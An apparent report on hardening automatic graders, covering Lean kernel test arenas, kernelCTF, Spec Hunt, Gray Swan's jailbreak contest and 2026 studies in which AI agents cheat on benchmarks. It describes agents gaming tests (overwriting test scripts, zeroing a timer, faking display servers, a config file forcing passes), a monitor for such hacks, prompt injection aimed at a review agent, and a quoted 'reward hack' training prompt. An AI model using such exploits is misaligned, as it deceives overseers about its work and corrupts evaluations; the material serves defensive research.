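The tests run automatically, but people decide the labels. On the arena's first day, Hanson questioned nanoda's only recorded failure, which was accepting a "theorem" whose type was not a statement. Nobody can derive False from that. Breitner agreed that the case was borderline, but pointed out that the official kernel and lean4lean both rejected such theorems and that there was little else to use as a specification. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, added the missing check within half an hour.

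The 30 corner cases are tests on which checkers may reasonably differ, and they don't affect the ranking. Several involve eta, the rule that a record equals the record rebuilt from its fields, which some checkers apply more widely than others. In one test, the official kernel rejects a proof that nano-lean accepts, and as far as anyone knows neither answer endangers soundness. If the arena treated the official kernel as always right, developers would have to copy its quirks to get full marks. Copying can also carry over bugs, which is how lean4lean got the phantom-parameter bug.

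Breitner also set a small bounty, with unusually clear terms for such a small prize. In February he offered a drink at the next Lean event to anyone who found a hole in the mini kernel, a simple checker he wrote for a part of Lean's logic. He excluded one gap he already knew about, a missing check for duplicate declarations, and warned that some of his other design choices were risky. Every hole would become a new test, because it would show that the existing tests had missed something.

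### A secret as proof of success: kernelCTF

Some attacks can't be judged by comparing an answer with a label. Google's kernelCTF invites people to break into Linux through its kernel, the core of the operating system (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). Google runs a stated version of Linux on a virtual machine, where entrants can run a program as an ordinary user inside a sandbox. A secret string, called the flag, is kept outside the sandbox, where only the administrator account can read it. An entrant who submits the correct flag must therefore have gained control of the system.

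*I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes the challenge from an entrant's side. Anand developed his exploit on a local copy of the system, where he could restart the machine and attach a debugger, but only Google's server could issue a real flag. A crash or a persuasive explanation would not have counted. Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that a report should include a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it happened, and that the maintainers refuse programs supplied without source code.

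The flag settles whether an attack worked, but Google needs further rules to decide what to pay. Google's published scale for the main target, a recent long-term release of Linux, is as follows:

| Condition | Payment |
|---|---|
| Working exploit | $21,337 |
| Succeeds in at least 90% of runs | +$10,000 |
| Works without a feature called unprivileged user namespaces | +$20,000 |
| Uses a flaw that was neither public nor patched | +$20,000 |

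The total is $71,337. An exploit for the version of Linux that Google uses in its cloud earns another $21,000, or half that if it relies on either of two features that are frequent sources of flaws. With the full $21,000, the reward comes to $92,337. SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google* reports that Nebula Security received that amount for GhostLock, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2011. When Google (2023) launched kernelCTF, it set the maximum for one submission at $133,337, which includes rewards for other targets and for new techniques.

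Only the first valid submission for each long-term release qualifies for the base reward, and Google moves to a new release every two to four weeks. Anand captured a real flag in 2026 and reported the attack as a success, but somebody had already claimed the place for that release. Judging whether an attack is valid separately from whether it came first avoids a good deal of argument, because an entrant can accept "valid but late" more easily than "invalid".

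Google uses patches to decide which flaws are duplicates. If one patch fixes several flaws, Google assumes they share a cause and pays once for each target. If developers fix the same flaw in two separate patches, the flaw still counts as one. The rule is easy to apply but sometimes unfair, because a programmer may fix two unrelated flaws in the same patch.

The flag also lets entrants prove a break without revealing it. If no patch exists yet, the entrant submits the flag with a hash of the exploit file. Any change to the file would change the hash. The entrant then reports the flaw to the Linux developers and sends Google the file after the patch is out. If the file matches the hash, Google knows the entrant had this exploit when they captured the flag.

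Another kernelCTF target runs Linux with experimental defences. Google updates it less often, leaving known flaws in place so that entrants can concentrate on getting past the defences. An exploit counts only if it clearly defeats them. Capturing the flag doesn't prove that, so somebody has to study how the exploit works. Google also uses discretion when it rewards new techniques. People make these judgements only after a machine has confirmed that the attack works.

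For a proof checker, an accepted proof of False can count as a break, because False has no valid proof. Other graders need a similar result that is impossible without an exploit, such as full marks on a sorting task for a program that fails to sort a list.

### Two programs that should agree: Spec Hunt

Spec Hunt, run by the investment firm Paradigm, needs neither a secret nor a list of correct answers. Its target, solidity-lean, is a mathematical model written in Lean. It models Solidity, a programming language for contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Given a contract and a call to one of its functions, the model computes what should happen. Participants try to find a contract for which the model and a real Ethereum system give different results.

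In a made-up example, a contract divides −7 by 2 and returns a whole number. Solidity rounds towards zero and gives −3. If the model rounded down, it would give −4, and the contract would reveal a flaw in the model. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, because Ethereum's behaviour is right by definition.

According to Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits one file with the contract and a comment that names the function to call and the values to give it. Paradigm's software builds the call, runs it on both systems, and compares whether the call succeeded, what it returned, any error data, the events it logged and the contents of storage afterwards. The results must match exactly. Entrants can add a note about the difference they expect, but the measured result decides.

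Paradigm argues that there is nothing to "escape" into because entrants never write the code that does the measuring. The format rules out tricks like the doctored object in the earlier sorting example. A check before the comparison also rejects files with imports, low-level assembly code or other features outside the challenge's scope. Paradigm excludes results that depend on the cost of running a contract or on the state of the blockchain, since a difference there would not be evidence about the model.

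The process is still exposed at the review step, where an AI agent reviews each submission, finds the cause of any real difference, writes a repair and merges it into the model. An entrant could hide instructions to that agent in the contract's text, so Paradigm screens each file for them first. If the screen failed, the exact comparison would offer limited protection, because the same agent runs it and can change the model. It would be safer to have an ordinary program run the comparison and an agent that cannot award points make the repair.

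The reviewers also use the repair to identify duplicates. They test each new submission on the repaired model and count it as a duplicate if the difference has disappeared. Rewriting the same trick in a hundred contracts therefore earns one point. As with kernelCTF, a broad repair might also remove a second, unreported flaw, and its finder would then lose the credit. This matters less in Spec Hunt, where the only prize is a point on the leaderboard.

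Comparing a program with a reference is only as reliable as the reference. Ethereum is an ideal reference because the model is meant to imitate it. Two Lean kernels are harder to use this way because a disagreement may be a harmless corner case. Both can also be wrong together, as when they accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

### An AI judge with people behind it: Gray Swan

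No program can measure whether a model's reasoning is harmful by comparing two outputs. From May 10 to May 31, 2025, Gray Swan ran the *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, in which participants tried to make models plan harmful acts in their reasoning, even if the final answers looked innocent. Under the rules, a panel of AI judges decided whether each attempt met the published criteria for that kind of harm. People could review the attempts that the AI judges approved, and participants could appeal rejections.

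Manual review can catch submissions that were wrongly accepted, while appeals bring wrongly rejected ones to the organisers' attention. A submission accepted on appeal kept its original submission time, so a participant would not lose a prize for speed because of a judge's mistake.

Participants could read the judges' instructions and see how the judges had scored each attempt. This made the target much clearer but also helped anyone trying to fool the judges instead of breaking the model. For some tasks, Gray Swan ran each attack on several test cases written in advance, so a single lucky answer was less likely to win. The contest's first week had no prizes, partly to test the new system before money depended on it.

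Gray Swan's contest with the British institute produced 62,000 successful attacks. One person spending two minutes on each would need about 2,000 hours to check them all by hand. Organisers of a contest that large can manually check only the prizewinners, a sample, or the attempts on which several AI judges disagree.

Gray Swan also counted breaks differently from Google and Paradigm. Each participant could score once for each harmful behaviour on each model, even with a trick that another participant had already used. Of the prize money, $15,000 went to the participants with the most breaks and $5,000 to the first to break a model on every target behaviour in a round. This is a fair way to rank attackers, but the total number of breaks is a poor measure of how many distinct flaws the models have. The organisers would still have to group the attacks by cause to plan repairs.

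The rules banned automated tools and required people to write every attack by hand. A contest for a checker that will face AI optimizers needs a broader definition of the attacker, or it will leave out the attacks that matter most.

### Does a wrongly stated theorem count?

All these procedures assume that the challenge has the right target. A Lean kernel can work perfectly while checking a theorem that doesn't mean what it is claimed to mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. A user can also redefine the natural numbers so that an easy statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

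Such mismatches also occur without any intent to deceive. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did.

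Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those lines carefully, and considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

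That evidence counts only against mistakes in the definitions that would have made the theorem false, because then no proof should exist. Axiom's system could still have proved the theorem if a mistake had made it weaker or easier.

Whether a wrong statement counts as a break depends on who wrote it. It does not count in a challenge to the kernel, because the kernel correctly accepted a valid proof of the statement it received. If the solver writes both the statement and the proof, a mismatch with the intended theorem is a flaw in the solver's claim. Comparator's separate challenge file prevents this, but the file's author can make the same mistake. If a solver gets credit for a hard theorem by proving a trivial version of it, the benchmark's owner should count that as a break even though the kernel worked correctly, because the score is wrong and the owner can repair it.

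Some wrong statements are easy to identify. An attacker can refute Xena's example of a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem by setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A short Lean proof that the statement is false is enough to confirm the error, and an ordinary kernel can check that proof. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the attacker can submit a proof of False from those assumptions. Statements that are merely too weak are more difficult to judge. A program can confirm that the formal theorem has a two-line proof, but someone who knows the subject must decide whether the intended theorem was harder to prove.

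An audit of five Lean benchmarks in June 2026 produced 4,833 findings and certified 398 of them, about 8%, mechanically. If most of the others need an expert's judgement, paying for every alleged misstatement would recreate the problem that overwhelmed Google's reviewers. Benchmark owners could instead pay automatically for machine-checked refutations and review disputes about meaning in a separate, slower process. They can also avoid some mistakes by using Mathlib's statements of famous theorems, which people have already reviewed.

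### Tuning a checker to the public tests

The Lean Kernel Arena publishes nearly all its tests, leaving out only the largest files. Anyone can download the 97 invalid proofs and 140 of the valid ones, so authors can see exactly what their checkers got wrong. The arena's tutorial tests introduce Lean's features one at a time, and writing them helped uncover problems in both nanoda and lean4lean.

A public test suite can also mislead. In the crudest case, a program could store the fingerprints of the 97 invalid files, reject those and accept everything else. It would have no false accepts or false rejects in the arena but would be useless as a checker. Anyone who read its code would notice, but subtler tuning is harder to see. Suppose an AI agent writes a checker and changes it until every test passes. If an invalid proof contains an odd pattern, the agent may add a rule against the pattern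 without understanding the error, and the checker will accept a slightly different proof with the same error. The agent may not intend to cheat, but it is optimizing for passing the tests, much as a model in training is optimized for its grader's score.

The arena has some protection against this. Several invalid proofs are paired with valid ones that use the same feature correctly, so a checker that rejects every proof containing a very large number, for example, loses marks on the valid one. Timing on big libraries such as Mathlib is also harder to fake than timing on small tests. On one small test, nano-lean runs about 11,000 times as fast as the official kernel, compared with 32 times on Mathlib. The larger figure may simply reflect a better method for an unusual case, but it is a poor guide to everyday speed.

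Even an honest checker that passes every test may have serious flaws. In February, Breitner wrote that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could pass every test in the arena, although not all three at the same time. By the end of July, people had found soundness bugs in the official kernel that none of those tests had exposed. In November, eleven checkers passed every test in a larger set.

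Hidden tests make tuning easier to detect. The organisers keep some tests private and compare each checker's score on them with its public score. Suppose they have 50 hidden invalid proofs. A tuned checker that mishandles one in five unfamiliar invalid proofs would get all 50 right with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A careful checker that mishandles one in a hundred would get all 50 right about 60% of the time. Hidden tests are therefore good at exposing memorised answers but much worse at finding rare bugs.

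Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If authors can submit as often as they like and see a total score each time, they can change one rule at a time and gradually work out from the scores what the tests contain. Organisers can slow this down by limiting submissions or reporting only rough scores, but they eventually need new tests.

The arena already works in rounds, because results are comparable only while the tests, the checkers and the version of Lean stay the same. It could keep each round's new tests private until the round ends, then publish them and write replacements. Authors could still learn from the old tests, and outsiders could dispute a wrong label, as Hanson did with nanoda, though only after the round. Spec Hunt gets a similar effect without hiding anything, since each successful entry is a new test and leads to a repair.

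New attacks would make the best hidden tests, but an attack that works on a kernel people are using also exposes an unfixed flaw. The organisers should send it to the maintainers immediately, even if other entrants can't see it until the next round.

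## Can AI agents find and repair flaws in automatic graders?

A public challenge depends on outside attackers, but a benchmark's owner can also have one AI agent look for exploits in the grader and another repair it. Several research groups tried this in 2026 on benchmarks that AI companies use to compare models, and their agents found exploits in a large share of the tasks. The best repairs cost a few dollars per task and stopped most attacks by agents that could see only the task. But agents that could read the repaired grader's code could still exploit it on most tasks.

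### How many tasks can an agent cheat on?

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line, for example to configure a server or fix a script. Each task comes with its own tests. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the tests without doing the work, and gave them the task description but not the tests' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

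In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like a display server, and some replaced the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the three expected ones. A patch against one of these tricks does not block the other two. In another task, agents had to write a script that diagnoses failing disks from raw data, and one agent's script looked only at the file names, such as "failing_hdd".

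An agent told to cheat sometimes solves the task properly instead, so passing the tests does not prove a hack. To build *Terminal Wrench*, a public dataset of 3,632 hacks, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model read the record of each of the 4,848 passing attempts, and it classed 75% of them as hacks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of the honest solutions (1,027), while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 38. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 6%, and the check could not reveal hacks that the language model had mistaken for honest work.

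Hacks are harder to detect without the agent's written reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues tuned a monitor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of the hacks when it saw the full record, but only 44% when it saw just the commands and their results. The monitor would probably catch less than 82% in everyday use because, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out, the full records include the instruction to cheat.

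The 16% is best treated as a low estimate. Some of the benchmarks overlap, and Bercovich and colleagues count 331 of the 1,860 distinct tasks as hackable. In October, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) counted 409, or 22%, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the best known of the five benchmarks, they counted 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13. All three papers report the same 3,632 hacks, so the differences seem to come from how the researchers counted tasks rather than from new attacks.

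Attackers who study a benchmark's code do far better. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an agent built at the University of California, Berkeley had scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving any tasks. By May the team had a tool called BenchJack, which reads a benchmark's code, lists its weak points and writes a working exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them.

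A single flaw often exposed all or nearly all of a benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, runs its tests in the same container (an isolated software environment) that holds the agent's code. Before testing, it restores the official test files but leaves new files in place. An agent can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing program loads automatically, changing every result to "passed". Terminal Bench had a comparable flaw that exposed nearly all of its 89 tasks. The much lower figures in the other audit reflect what models find when given only the task description.

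Even tests that nobody has tampered with can be too weak to reject wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write wrong solutions to 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tests for 14 of those tasks accepted at least one. Across 134 sets of published results, models scored 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. This suggests that weak tests inflate published scores, but it doesn't show that the models cheated, because weak tests also pass honest mistakes.

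### How the hacker-fixer loop works

One round of patching is often not enough. Wang and colleagues had an agent patch the ten benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The others had deeper problems that no small patch could fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

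A low hack rate can also mislead, because a grader that rejects everything has a hack rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore used three agents in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. The hacker attacks the grader, the fixer patches it, and the solver checks that honest work still passes.

1. Before the loop begins, the solver attempts the original task up to four times. The researchers drop any task it cannot solve.
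2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task, and reads a summary of its earlier failures before each new try. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust against that hacker.
3. The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If the fixer decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the grader alone. Three such verdicts in a row also end the loop.
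4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched grader. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop then repeats from the attack step for up to ten rounds. Each patch closes the easiest route, so the hacker has to look for another.

Two additions help the loop find more exploits. The first lets the hacker read the grader's code, even though the attackers the researchers want to stop cannot read it. Access to the code helps a weak model find flaws that only a stronger model would find without it.

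KernelBench, one of the two hardened benchmarks, shows how much access to the grader's code can matter. It asks for fast GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, unrelated to the kernels of Lean or Linux. A submission's score is its speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by its own. A hacker agent that had read this formula slowed down the reference with pointless multiplications instead of speeding up its own program, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on the same task, agents without the code never found this trick.

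The other addition is a shared defence pool, which stores repairs for tasks that use the same grading code. KernelBench's timer shows why this is useful. The grader calls a Python function to read the clock before and after the submitted program runs, then subtracts the first reading from the second. The submitted program can replace that function with one that always returns 0, which makes the measured time 0 and the reported speedup infinite. A fixer can block this by checking that the clock function is still the original, or by moving the timing to a separate process that the submission cannot alter.

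All KernelBench tasks use this timer, so without a shared pool, 100 fixers would each have to discover the same repair. A fixer uploads to the pool any repair that isn't specific to its own task, and the others import it in a later round. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

### Why the loop worked better on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. For attacks with known exploits, they gave the attacker descriptions of tricks others had published. For fresh attacks, they told it only to cheat.

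| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before | After the loop | After a later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, fresh attacks | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% | – |
| Terminal Bench, fresh attacks | 39% | 17% | – |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% | – |

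The success rate of fresh attacks by another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fell from 61% to 0% on KernelBench. But the loop's final grader for KernelBench also rejected all the honest solutions. To save money, the researchers had replaced the AI solver with the benchmark's own reference solution. KernelBench's instructions show agents how to submit GPU code through a function called load_inline, which the reference solution never uses. One patch disabled something that load_inline needs, but the loop kept it because the reference solution still passed.

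One fixer noticed the problem in round 11 and narrowed the patch. But by the final round, the loop had imported the broader version from the shared pool again, which shows that such a pool can spread mistakes as well as fixes. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest program that the grader had wrongly rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two defences, which restored the acceptance rate of honest solutions to 98% without letting any of the test attacks through. When the researchers applied the same change to the grader from round 5, the success rate of known exploits rose from 5% to 41%, because the later defences were not yet in place.

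Rajan found a similar problem in tests that an AI wrote to block exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed the correct solution. One relied on the false assumption that a function for encoding web text does the opposite. A language model that only read the tests approved repairs for 10 of 11 tasks. When Rajan ran each test on the correct solution and discarded those that failed it, only 3 repaired tasks remained. Letting the AI try again raised the number to 9. Running new tests on a known correct solution is worthwhile, but the load_inline failure shows that one correct solution is not enough.

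The 0% for attacks on KernelBench also calls for caution because the test used a fixed set of attacks. The researchers collected 133 attacks with known exploits and 49 new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the same submissions against each version of the grader. That is a fair test of attackers who submit once and never learn the result, but a model in training receives its score after every attempt and could adapt to a patched grader.

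Terminal Bench was harder, partly because its tests differ from task to task, so a repair to one often doesn't help another. KernelBench has one grader for all its tasks, so the loop could direct attacks from a hundred tasks at the same code.

The eight known exploits were also of a kind that the loop's hacker rarely found. People had devised them all, and they target the software around the tests. In the most successful one, the agent leaves a small program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with one that awards full marks. This worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after. The agent and the tests share a container and normally have the same permissions, so the agent can often overwrite a patched test as easily as the original. After hardening, at least one of the eight exploits still worked on 92% of the tasks.

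Better tests cannot fix some tasks. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents, but from inside the container the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

Repaired graders also rejected honest solutions on Terminal Bench, even though the loop used an AI solver there. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The check blocked cheats but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. A single pass by the solver shows only that the grader still accepts one honest solution.

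### Moving the grader out of the agent's reach

In October, Zeng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first loop, changed the order of work by moving the grader to a separate container before starting the loop. They call their aim weak-to-strong hardening, which means using today's weaker models to prepare graders for stronger future models. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened the graders for Terminal Bench and for SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra hardened those for KernelBench. The test attackers were the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

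To separate the grader, a program runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, notes which files the solution changes, and lists the files that the grader needs. When an agent finishes a task, only the listed files go to a fresh container, where the tests run, so a background program or a doctored copy of Python stays behind. The fixer can shorten the list later. In one programming task, the list at first covered the whole project folder, so an agent could still send altered tests to the fresh container. The fixer cut the list to the one source file that the task was about.

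Each patch must then pass three checks. A language model reviews whether the patch removes a real requirement or changes what the task asks for. The system reruns known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader attempts the task. On one task, all 11 known solutions passed with the patch in place, but the new solver used a helper file that was missing from the list. The fixer added the file and kept the rest of the patch.

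The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker in most of the tests.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed | Before | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal Bench (102 tasks)** | | | |
| Fresh attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solutions | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
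| **SETA (155 tasks)** | | | |
| Fresh attacks | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| Known exploits | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| Honest solutions | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| **KernelBench (53 tasks)** | | | |
| Fresh attacks | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Known exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Honest solutions | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |

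These results largely explain the earlier failure on Terminal Bench. The same eight known exploits that the first loop had barely weakened mostly stopped working once the tests ran in another container. When the new loop ran without this separation, known exploits still succeeded in 82% of attempts. The two studies used different tasks and attackers, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but moving the tests clearly did more against these exploits than many rounds of patching.

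The pass rate for honest solutions on Terminal Bench also fell less, by about 2 points for Opus 5 compared with 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the earlier study. Without the three checks, it fell to 71%. The drop on SETA was larger than Opus 5's 2 points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate falling from 92.5% to 84.5%.

Relying heavily on these repairs is risky because attackers with access to the grader's code often still succeed. After hardening, Opus 5 succeeded in 63% of attempts with the code on Terminal Bench and 81% on KernelBench, where it never succeeded without the code. Much of the remaining protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing what the tests check. That is a weak assumption for a public benchmark, since its code may be in a model's training data or easy to find through a web search.

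A "robust" label from the loop is similarly limited. On one KernelBench task, the fixer made five repairs, the hacker then failed three times, and the loop stopped. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the real work to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not count it. The researchers also report that 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit withstood three fresh attacks each. But if an attack works one time in five, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

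More rounds of hardening helped, but with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5's success rate with access to the grader's code was 96% before the loop, 77% after two rounds, 73% after five and 63% after fifteen. The hardening cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench. These figures are recorded model fees and leave out some of the checks. At that price, an owner could afford to repeat the process whenever a stronger model came out.

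Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop for finding exploits. People still do some of this work. Efroni notes that version 2.1 of the benchmark revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a review by users.

### A testbed with known flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary benchmark has, or therefore what share of them a hacker found. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws themselves. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, the group's collection of about 750 programming problems. Djinn has 26 types of exploit, each with its own deliberately vulnerable grader, and one secure grader. In an easy type, a program passes if it contains a particular comment. In a harder one, the program can alter the inputs the grader uses to work out the expected answers.

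Every problem in EleutherAI's *Djinn* comes with a correct solution, which must pass both a secure and a vulnerable grader, and a working exploit, which must pass only the vulnerable one, according to the project's documentation. Subtracting the secure grader's score from the vulnerable grader's gives a simple measure of cheating. An exploit scores 1 − 0 = 1, a correct program 1 − 1 = 0, and a program that fails both 0 − 0 = 0. But if the vulnerable grader runs too few tests, an honest program with a bug also scores 1, and many of the apparent hacks in an early training run were programs like this.

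EleutherAI tried to observe reward hacking emerging in training, but found it surprisingly hard to produce. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to cheat unless the prompt asked them to. The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A grader that seems safe when one model trains on it may therefore fail with another.

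In a later experiment, EleutherAI trained a small Qwen model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, on documents describing how to exploit graders, including djinn's. When prompted to cheat, it succeeded in 2.1% of attempts before any reinforcement learning, compared with 0.9% for the original model. It favoured three types of exploit, and reinforcement learning on problems with many opportunities for those exploits made it cheat almost constantly within tens of training steps. This did not happen when such problems were scarce. If the pattern holds for larger models, developers who remove most of the exploitable tasks may prevent habitual cheating, even if some flaws remain.

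### Rewarding a model for reporting exploits

Developers can look for flaws in a grader before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing graders, which means feeding them many generated answers to see which wrong ones pass. Training is also a large-scale search for exploits, and the model being trained could report the ones it finds to the developers.

Some developers already tell models during training that cheating is allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make a model less likely to learn to deceive people in general. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which first describes the training run as a test of the graders and then includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The graders improve only if somebody studies the resulting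 hacks and makes repairs.

Several people have proposed rewarding models for reporting exploitable tasks. A model could stop and explain how a task can be exploited, and if the report proved correct, the model would receive slightly more than full marks, say 110%. The developers would then repair the grader or withdraw the task.

The scheme depends on an easy way to confirm reports. In one version, the model submits two nearly identical wrong answers, one with the exploit and one without. If the first passes and the second fails, the exploit is real. In another, a weaker model receives instructions for using the exploit, and the report counts if that model's scores rise sharply. Developers could also include tasks with planted flaws to see whether the model reports them or quietly uses them. Tasks they believe to be secure would help catch false reports.

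The main objection is that the model will learn to fool the human or automated judge of the reports. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, an accepted report earns 1.1, and a rejected report earns nothing. On a task that the model solves 5% of the time, false reports score better on average once the judge accepts more than about 4.5% of them, because 1.1 × 0.045 is about 0.05. If a rejected report loses half a point, the judge would have to accept about 34% of false reports before they scored better. A gentler proposal lets the model try the task again after an honest mistake, but then a false report carries no penalty, and even a tiny chance of acceptance makes it worth filing. The proposal therefore adds penalties for models that often file false reports.

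The bonus may also be too small to discourage cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task, again scored with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Five fail and earn 0, two use an exploit and earn 1, and one reports the exploit and earns 1.1. The average is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the report gets a weight of about +1.4, the exploits +1.2 and the failures −0.8. Training would push the model towards using the exploit almost as hard as towards reporting it. Developers would need to drop the two exploiting attempts from training once they had confirmed the report. They should be wary of penalizing a model for an exploit it has reported, because that could teach it not to report exploits.

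Training runs many attempts in parallel, so a single flaw could produce thousands of reports before anyone repairs it. Having people check every report may stall training, while a model that checks them becomes another learned grader for the model in training to exploit. Rewarding reports may also make a model better at finding exploits, a skill that a dishonest user could put to other uses. Some critics doubt that announcing the bonus would have much effect by itself, since reinforcing high-scoring behaviour does not necessarily make a model pursue high scores. The proposers had not tested these ideas.

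Developers could avoid most of the judging by rewarding only reports that an ordinary program can confirm, such as proof that the agent can read a file or reach a network that should be closed to it. This narrower scheme would suit flaws that come from poor separation between agent and grader. It would miss programs that pass every test but do none of the real work, which are the most common kind of exploit in Terminal Wrench (2,243 of the 3,632 hacks).

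## Can graders that are themselves language models be hardened this way?

Graders that are themselves language models can be only partly hardened this way. Developers have patched them against known exploits, and some patches have kept working while a model trained against them, but new searches still find new exploits. The most reliable designs so far give the language model a small, well-defined part of the judgement and leave the rest to an ordinary program.

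### Repairing a grader that has no exact rule

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a parameter that Lean's kernel did not check. Nobody had to debate what a repaired kernel should do, because Lean's logic has exact rules and the kernel had failed to apply one of them.

A learned grader is trained on examples of good judgement, such as essays that teachers have marked, rather than given explicit rules. Its developers hope it will apply the same judgement to new essays. Suppose it gives top marks to an essay full of invented footnotes. The developers can give that essay a low mark and add it to the training examples. The retrained grader may then recognise invented footnotes, but it may also mark down honest essays with many footnotes, or miss slightly different kinds of invention. Retraining changes numbers that the model uses for all its judgements, so nobody can tell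 from reading the changes what else they affect.

Gupta and Joshi describe one of the few attempts to harden a judge and then train a model against it. Li and colleagues retrained a language model judge on short strings that had fooled it. In later training runs, false accepts fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight of the collapses that false accepts had caused. Retraining helped, but the underlying weakness remained. When the researchers searched for new strings, they found some that got 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers past the hardened judges.

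### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

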